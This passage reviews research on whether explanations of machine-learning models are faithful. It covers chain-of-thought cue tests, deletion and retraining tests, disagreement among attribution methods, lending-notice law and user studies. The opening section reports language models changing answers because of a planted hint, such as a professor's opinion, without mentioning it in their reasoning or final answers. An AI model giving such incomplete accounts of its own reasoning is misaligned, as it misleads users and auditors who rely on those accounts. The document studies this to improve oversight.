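Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who found that cues changed models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. Young also reports a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and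 DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three automated ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

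A keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it. The final answers may instead be too short to repeat everything in the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test treats every omission as unfaithfulness, when the account may only be incomplete. In their main experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the cue test. They then applied two other tests to the failures. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other adjusts the model's weights until it unlearns a step of the reasoning, then checks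 whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. For some models, more than half of the failures passed one of these tests.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it was close to 90% for one model, though below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with more samples as evidence of incompleteness. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention would be

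$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89$$

so the 90% figure is compatible with a model that leaves the professor out 87% of the time. Someone who reads a single chain of thought gets little comfort from the other 15.

Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They gave the model the original question without the cue, but pasted in the chain of thought that it had written under the cue's influence. The average change in the probability $p_h$ of the suggested answer is

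$$\mathbb E\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is the original question, $c$ is the original chain of thought and $c_h$ is the one written with the cue. With the professor cue, this was above zero for all three models, even though the pasted text did not mention the professor. The text therefore helps to produce the answer and is not just a justification added to it.

Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A, and the argument then leads it to answer A. The chain of thought passes the three-dots test because the answer depends on the argument. It fails the cue test because it doesn't mention the professor's opinion. It may satisfy a teacher who is checking the steps of the argument, but it will mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model defers to professors.

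Their results also depend on an automated judge that was often wrong about whether a text mentioned the cue. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the cue actually did, and it identified only 31% of the texts that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two alternative tests on texts that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

Researchers can plant the cue in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts sentences telling the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and checks whether the model discloses this. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the reasoning from different points to see whether a cue acts all at once or as a slight bias that builds up.

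All these tests have to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly for this reason. It adds that asking a model to explain its answer may change how it reaches the answer.

### Deleting what the explanation names

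In ordinary use nobody has planted a feature, so there is no known answer to compare an explanation with. Most tests then alter the input and watch the output. Two common ones apply to an explanation that picks out a set of words $R$ from a text $x$:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, $x^{R}$ is the text with only the chosen words, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the chosen words are enough to keep the score up. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the score falls without them. (The names are easy to confuse, and Kamp and colleagues swap the two descriptions in their text, though their formulas are right.)

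Suppose a model gives a three-word text 0.6 if it contains word $a$ or word $b$, and adds 0.4 if it contains word $c$. The full text, which contains all three words, scores 1.

| Explanation | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
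| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Among the one-word explanations, {a} is better on sufficiency and {c} on comprehensiveness. Word $a$ contributes more than $c$ when it stands alone, but deleting it changes nothing because $b$ is still there. The two tests also disagree about two-word explanations, since {a, c} is better on sufficiency and {a, b} on comprehensiveness.

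A third test, infidelity, applies to attributions. It checks how well the attributions $\phi$ predict the change in score when someone subtracts a random disturbance $I$ from the input:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower infidelity is better. If the disturbance deletes one word at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attributions (0, 0, 0.4) get an infidelity of 0, and the Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), get 0.06. If the disturbance deletes two words at a time, (0, 0, 0.4) gets 0.12 and the Shapley values still get 0.06. The ranking reverses even though the model, the formula and both explanations stay the same.

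Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A film review reduced to three words is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall because the fragment is strange, not because it lacks information the model used. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem when they combine features into people who could not exist.

A change in sufficiency can be hard to interpret. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model to predict which human-rights articles a court case involved, with and without a penalty meant to discourage stereotypes. The penalty left accuracy and fairness unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have become less faithful to the new models, or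 the new models may have performed worse on fragments of text. Either could worsen the sufficiency score, so the score alone cannot show which happened.

The tests can also give every method nearly the same score. When Kamp and colleagues applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to their coin-toss classifiers, all six methods scored close to zero, including the gradient, which strongly favoured some symbols. The scores were low because the classifiers' outputs hardly changed whichever symbols the researchers deleted. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures are unsuitable for models that have failed to learn their task.

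### Retraining after removal

Retraining avoids the unnatural inputs. In a procedure known as ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, researchers remove the highest-ranked features from every case, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls:

$$\text{drop}=\text{acc}(f,D)-\text{acc}(f',D')$$

where $f$ is the original model, $D$ is the original data, $D'$ is the data without those features and $f'$ is the new model. The new model has seen incomplete cases in training, so they no longer surprise it. If the explanations had found the important features, accuracy should fall a long way.

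Zhou and colleagues point out that ROAR, which removes the features an explanation names and retrains the model, can reject a correct explanation. Suppose two features predict the label equally well and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation names the first feature, but when researchers remove it and retrain, the new model uses the second. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the test rejects the explanation. ROAR measures whether the remaining data can replace a feature, which is useful to someone deciding what data to collect, but the original model may still have relied on a replaceable feature.

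### Three choices in every deletion test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why such conflicts are to be expected. They construct a model with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation. They then rewrite eight published tests in a single form:

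$$\text{faithfulness}=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

A test's designer has to choose which altered inputs ($\nu$) to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model ($\ell$), and how to combine the results into one number ($\mathcal A$). Deleting pairs of words instead of single words is a choice of altered inputs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in their inputs and in whether a fall in the score is good or bad. A tester who averages the results may approve an explanation that a tester who looks at the worst case would reject.

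Requiring explanations to be faithful does not settle these choices, because we can only judge accuracy against a definite claim. The explanation {a} might mean that $a$ is enough for a score of 0.6, which is true, or that the score would fall without $a$, which is false. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask what people will take an explanation to mean in a given setting, rather than look for the one correct test. This is better than averaging several tests, which would mix answers to different questions.

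But their account covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it excludes ROAR. It also treats faithfulness as accuracy about a model's behaviour, so even a perfect score on all eight tests doesn't establish how the model computed its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem for language models, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

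### Notices to refused credit applicants

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to lending, where the law requires explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave any out. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

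According to Shanklin and colleagues, these requirements remain in force as of 2026. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars confirming that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. A 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B but kept the notices.

The official interpretation does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, the invented lender's refused applicant scores furthest below average on debt (10 points below) and years in the job (6 points below). Suppose applicants who only just pass have an average income of 70, debt of 25 and 5 years in the job. She scores 5 points below their average on income, 4 below on years in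 the job and level with it on debt. A lender giving two reasons could therefore cite her debt and short time in the job, or her income and short time in the job. Both notices would be accurate and would follow an official example.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with people near the threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and show them where they fell short. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the choice of comparison group.

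It does not settle what to do when factors interact. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting reasons by Shapley value, using an approved applicant as the baseline, and the bank later applied for a patent. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

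Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. A lender could detect both kinds of case by rerunning its model with factors changed one at a time and in pairs, but under the law the lender still decides which results are the principal reasons.

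## How often explanation methods disagree, and why

Two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different reasons for a refusal because they used different explanation methods. In the earlier example of the invented lender, four explanations of one refusal put three different features first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often such conflicts arise with real models and how people deal with them.

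They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into some form of disagreement. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the 84% describes people who routinely compare explanations. It does not measure the share of predictions with conflicting explanations.

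Nearly all participants (24 of 25) thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked for conflicts over which features ranked highest (21 people), whether a feature counted for or against the output (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One participant had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction based on the first explanation but not the second.

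### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them concern the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the top features of two explanations, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if its position and sign both match.

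The other two measures compare the order of any $n$ features that the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two lists.

For the refused applicant, SHAP gave +5 for income, −10 for debt and −6 for years in the job. LIME gave +4, −12 and −8, and gradient times input gave +30, −25 and +6. With $k=2$, and all three features for the last two measures, the scores are:

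| Measure | SHAP and LIME | SHAP and gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1 | 0.33 |

SHAP and LIME agree perfectly by every measure, although all their numbers differ.

### Results for tables, text and images

The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They increased the number of samples until adding more hardly changed the explanations, or used far more samples than is usually recommended. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement they found, and people who keep a program's default settings may see more disagreement.

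Two of the four datasets were tables. One had seven features, including race, for 4,937 defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant low or high risk. The other had 20 features for 1,000 German loan applicants. On both, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants.

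Feature agreement was higher on the COMPAS data, but high scores are easy to get there. The researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

Disagreement was stronger for the German applicants, partly because their data has more features. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in 20 with 20 features, compared with one time in seven with seven. Disagreement was also about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may be less able to recover the true explanation of a complicated model, and so go wrong in different ways. Their results fit equally well with another account, in which correct answers to different questions about a model can be further apart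 when the model is more curved.

For text, the researchers trained a network to sort sentences from news articles by topic and compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement over more than 90% of the top words, which may overstate the conflict. Suppose two methods rank a sentence's words in the same order, except that the first word in one ranking is twelfth in the other. Every other word in the top 11 moves up a place, so rank agreement is 0, even though the two top-11 lists share ten words. Two random rankings of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of only 0.02.

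The less strict measures still show substantial disagreement. The gradient and gradient-times-input methods shared 61% of their top words. LIME's rank correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. But LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole regions of a photograph, and the gradient methods ranked single pixels. A person would hardly notice if a heat map moved by one pixel, but the ranking of 50,000 pixels could change almost completely. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that LIME and KernelSHAP are more consistent. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely one divides an image.

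### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, compared explanations of the COMPAS network. Each saw five pairs and was told to assume the network had correctly predicted a high risk. They thought the explanations in 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed.

This percentage is hard to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of how the researchers selected the cases. According to the main text, they wanted to show various levels of agreement, in which case the 68% partly reflects their selection. But according to an appendix, for each pair of methods they chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Participants would then have seen the cases where the methods agreed most, and typical cases would show less agreement.

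When participants saw a conflict, they could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was among the favourites, while gradient times input was picked only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation shown. Another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

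People who choose an explanation by intuition favor the one that seems most plausible. If a network relies on something strange, the faithful explanation will look wrong, and they will reject it when they most need it. Preferring newer papers is no better, because a method's age is unrelated to whether it answers the user's question.

Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had seen explanation methods disagree in it. Seven of the 14 used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no way to resolve disagreements, and two would measure how faithful the explanations were. The paper's figure of 86% for participants who relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure is rough, because it represents 12 of these 14 people.

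One participant who answered "it depends" wanted to know whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline person or to understand how the model behaved near this case. The study had not given participants an aim, so "it depends" was probably the best answer available.

### A feature with a cap

Suppose a lender gives one point for an applicant's first year in a job, in proportion to the time served, and nothing for later years. It adds half a point for each thousand dollars of savings:

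$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,1)+0.5\,x_2$$

An applicant with two years in her job and a thousand dollars saved scores 1.5. The gradient is 0 for years, because more time in the job would add nothing to her score, and 0.5 for savings.

Years in the job have the same effect here as the feature in Sundararajan and colleagues' flat example. The average slope for years in the job, along the line from a baseline of no job and no savings, is again 0.5, so integrated gradients gives that feature an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Savings have a slope of 0.5 throughout and get 0.5.

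| | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average slope along the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks savings first and integrated gradients rank years first. Both are right, because they answer different questions. The gradient shows that saving more would raise her score and that waiting another year would not. Integrated gradients show that, of her 1.5 points, one came from her years in the job and half a point from her savings.

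The middle row separates two causes of the conflict. Measuring the slope along the whole line instead of only at the applicant raises the value for years from 0 to 0.5, which makes the features' values equal. Multiplying that value by her two years then ranks years first.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues generalise this analysis. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the black box $f$ around a case $x_0$, by solving

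$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the case and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after the change. The methods differ in the changes they make, which define a neighbourhood, and in what $g$ has to match.

| Method | How it changes the case | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds vanishingly small noise | slopes |
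| SmoothGrad | adds noise of a chosen size | slopes |
| LIME with noise instead of bins | adds noise of a chosen size | outputs |
| Gradient times input | shrinks all features by the same tiny proportion | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | shrinks all features by the same random proportion | slopes |
| Occlusion | removes one feature at a time | outputs |
| LIME | switches random features off, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
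| KernelSHAP | switches random features off, favouring nearly empty and nearly full sets | outputs |

Matching slopes gives an average gradient because the mean of a list of numbers is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. The single slope for $g$ that best fits $f$'s slopes across the neighbourhood is therefore their average. For example, SmoothGrad with noise of one year would give years in the job a value of 0.16 in the capped model, because 16% of the noisy copies have less than one year.

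Integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by the input because they fit $g$ as a function of the proportion by which the case shrinks, not of the features themselves. Each weight therefore includes the feature's value. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to the loss would remove the multiplication. Integrated gradients would then return the average slopes in the middle row of the earlier table. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the framework.

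From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the smallest maximum error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. In the capped model, for applicants with between 0 and 2 years in the job, every straight line is wrong by at least 0.25 points somewhere. A flat line at 1 is right for an applicant with two years but one point too high for someone with none.

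The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It amounts to the fact that a straight line cannot fit a curve everywhere. The proof allows the second neighbourhood to be around whichever input the explanation fits worst, even one far from the case being explained. The theorem therefore does not prove that two reasonable neighbourhoods will give conflicting explanations of a given model. The table of methods is more useful for explaining real conflicts.

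An experiment by Han and colleagues supports the same point. They trained a neural network on the life-expectancy data and changed the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, the output should hardly change. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Methods score better on tests that use the same kind of change as they do, which is one reason why tests of faithfulness conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such tests on tabular data, and its title uses the name that Krishna and colleagues gave to conflicts between explanations.

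### Choosing by question

Han and colleagues recommend methods that exactly recover the black box if it is simple enough for $g$ to copy. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the version of LIME that adds noise qualify for continuous features such as income, while LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion qualify for features that are either on or off. None of the eight methods qualifies for discrete features with more than two values.

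On/off changes are a poor choice for continuous features because they can hide a feature's effect. Suppose an applicant's score rises and falls like a wave as a feature increases, and is zero both at the applicant's value and when the feature is zero. Switching the feature off by setting it to zero would leave the score unchanged, so the feature would appear irrelevant even though the score depends on it.

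But Han and colleagues' rule also assumes that people want a model's weights. For the original loan formula, it favours the gradient over SHAP. The gradient suits an applicant deciding whether to pay off debt, but not one who wants to know why she scored 11 points below average. The rule also does not set the size of the neighbourhood, which Han and colleagues leave to the user.

Sarpong and Commey go further and consider the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. This would help readers see that two explanations are answers to different questions, as with the two versions of Shapley values that disagree over a proxy.

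An explanation can also be wrong about the question it is meant to answer. As far as Han and colleagues know, LIME implementations do not hold out any of the altered copies of the input to test the linear model's fit, so the model may fit a small sample of copies and little else. If two runs of LIME with the same settings give different top features, the difference is an error, and deciding which question to ask will not resolve it.

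### Averaging the explanations

Instead of choosing one explanation method, a user could combine several. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposes ways to do this that make the combined explanation simpler or less sensitive to small changes in the input.

Averaging works when several explanations are noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as repeated runs of LIME, but works badly when they measure different quantities. In the capped model, the average of the gradient and integrated gradients is 0.5 for both features. An applicant would conclude that another year in her job would help as much as another thousand dollars of savings, when the extra year would not help at all. She would also be wrong about where her points came from. The average also mixes units, since the gradient is in points per year and integrated gradients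 are in points.

A vote among methods has a similar flaw, because the result doesn't depend on what the user wants to know. On continuous data, the other methods in Han and colleagues' experiment would outvote the gradient and SmoothGrad five to two.

### Training a model to have consistent explanations

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. While training a neural network, they reward it for agreement between its gradient and its integrated gradients. Training minimises

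$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{prediction error}-\lambda\bigl[\mu s+(1-\mu)p\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations, $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their values, $\mu$ sets the balance between the correlations and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement, but its description and results fit a minus.)

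The method worked on three datasets. On a Californian housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the two explanations rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement also improved between methods that were not used in training. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, for example, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on an electricity dataset, and they remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

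The researchers worried that the networks might reach agreement by making the explanations meaningless, so they tested this by adding columns of random numbers to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these columns among its top five features for 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. With random rankings, the figure would have been over 98%. The explanations were therefore not completely meaningless, but random columns are the easiest features to reject, and the test does not show whether the explanations rank the real features correctly.

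Networks trained to make explanation methods agree also became closer to linear. That alone did not produce the agreement, because a standard technique that made networks about equally linear barely improved it. Linearity might not be enough because methods can conflict even on an exactly linear model, as the gradient and gradient times input do on the original loan formula.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not make a model more interpretable. Their method also produces a different model, so it cannot help anyone understand one already in use. Some disagreement is also informative. In the capped model, the gradient and integrated gradients conflict because staying in a job stops adding benefit after a year, and a reader who saw both could work that out. A network trained to make them agree might lose the cap, which would be a mistake if longer service really made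 no difference to repayment.

### Agreement does not show faithfulness

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement between explanation methods could serve as a sanity check. This has some value, because when two methods that should give the same answer disagree, something has gone wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because methods can share an error. LIME and KernelSHAP both blank out regions of an image, so if the network reacts oddly to the blanks, both explanations will be wrong in the same way. Two saliency methods that trace edges would agree even about a network with random weights. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline both give (1, 0.5) in the capped model, but an applicant who stayed in her job for another year because they agreed would gain nothing.

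Agreement would be more convincing between methods with different weaknesses, such as an attribution and a direct query of the model.

### When the law requires an explanation

Conflicting explanations can be useful to an engineer, since each may reveal a different fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such situations cooperative, because everybody wants the most helpful explanation. A refused loan is an adversarial situation, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank, which has to explain it, would prefer that she didn't.

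Günther and colleagues illustrate the bank's freedom to choose an explanation with a model that predicted people's incomes from 12 features. For one person, SHAP gave a large attribution to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest to the ninth, although both used the same model and data. The bank can choose the method, its settings and often the group with which it compares the applicant, and she cannot tell that another choice would have given her different reasons. Günther and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can make explanations look harmless.

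Bordt and colleagues argue that this defeats the purposes of a legal right to an explanation. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation serves none of these purposes. A colleague has a reason to give good explanations, because people will stop trusting someone who keeps giving bad ones. That reason is much weaker for a bank explaining one refusal to a stranger.

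They also claim that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. That is right if it means that no single ranking of features answers every question, but the bank still can't say whatever it likes. In the capped model, telling the applicant that another year in her job would raise her score would be false, whichever method the bank used. If a law specified the question, the bank would have fewer true answers to choose from. The official examples for American credit notices show how much choice lenders still have when a regulator allows more than one comparison.

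European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues considered it unsettled whether this right included an explanation, and expected the EU's Court of Justice to decide. The court did so in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which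 then weighs the competing interests.

The judgment limits the explainer's freedom. An explanation of the principles "actually applied" has to be faithful, so a plausible account from a surrogate that uses different features should not be enough. How different data would have changed the result also has a definite answer, which the bank can find by rerunning its model but not by computing SHAP values.

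The bank would still have to decide which changes to report, the problem Sullivan raised about counterfactual explanations. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 counterfactual explanations and found very high disagreement between the methods that produced them. A malicious user with several explanations to choose from could include or exclude particular features at will. Requiring the bank to report the smallest sufficient change in each feature would remove much of this freedom, at least for changes to one feature at a time.

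Even an honest post-hoc explanation may not be enough to contest an algorithmic decision. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Freiesleben and others as showing that such explanations are insufficient. For instance, an applicant who suspects a bank of discrimination needs to know how it treats other people, and the explanation of her own case doesn't include that information.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside examiners can solve the problem by checking explanations. An examiner who sees only the decision and its explanation can at most check that the two are consistent. An examiner who can run the bank's model could check much more, but would do better to test the model's decisions directly.

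## Experiments with people who rely on explanations

An explanation helps a judge, a doctor or a loan applicant only if they draw the right conclusions from it. To find out whether people do, researchers give them a task, show some of them an explanation and compare the groups. A common measure of the result is the effect size

$$d=\frac{\text{mean with the explanation}-\text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation among people}}$$

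Researchers usually call an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen person with the explanation would score higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 56% of the time. An effect of 0.8 raises this to about 71%.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps give people this ability. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with an image classifier's label for each, then predicted its labels for seven new images.

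Some people saw saliency maps while they studied, but nobody saw maps during the test, because a map can reveal the label. A control group studied maps that highlighted the eye-catching parts of each image and did not depend on the classifier. The table gives the average share of labels that people predicted correctly, with about 30 people in each group.

| Images | No map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
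|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, which a saliency map is well suited to show. For the foxes, none of the six methods in the study did better than having no map. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted parts of the two foxes look too similar, so a map that marks the ears doesn't show which ear shape matters. This fits Rudin's complaint about saliency maps, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

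Methods that scored well on a deletion test of faithfulness were not more useful to people, and some were among the least useful. Tests of faithfulness often conflict, so this result may be as much evidence against the deletion test as against the usefulness of faithful explanations.

People can also fail to predict a model's output when they can see its formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and people either saw its formula or did not. Its predictions were the same in every group.

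In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's output (an effect of about 0.9, judging by the test statistics). People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) also found, in a study of 1,000 people, that accuracy fell as a model required more operations to work through. Eight features are very few for machine learning, so a model can be readable in principle and still be too hard for most readers to follow.

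### Catching a transparent model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by an implausible $700,000. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who did not see it, with an effect of about 0.2. The result was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

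In a third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, at nearly 0.4, but not among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the bathrooms. This is plausible, although the warning also spared people the hardest part of the task, which was noticing that the apartment was unusual.

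The finding is a problem for Rudin's argument that people would notice a fault in an interpretable model. But the researchers designed the strange apartment by reading the formula and seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. Transparency helped people who studied the model in advance to look for faults, though it hindered people who were estimating one price after another. A court that adopts a readable risk score would therefore still need someone to examine it before judges start using it.

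The participants were not property experts, and the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better if they had copied its predictions.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

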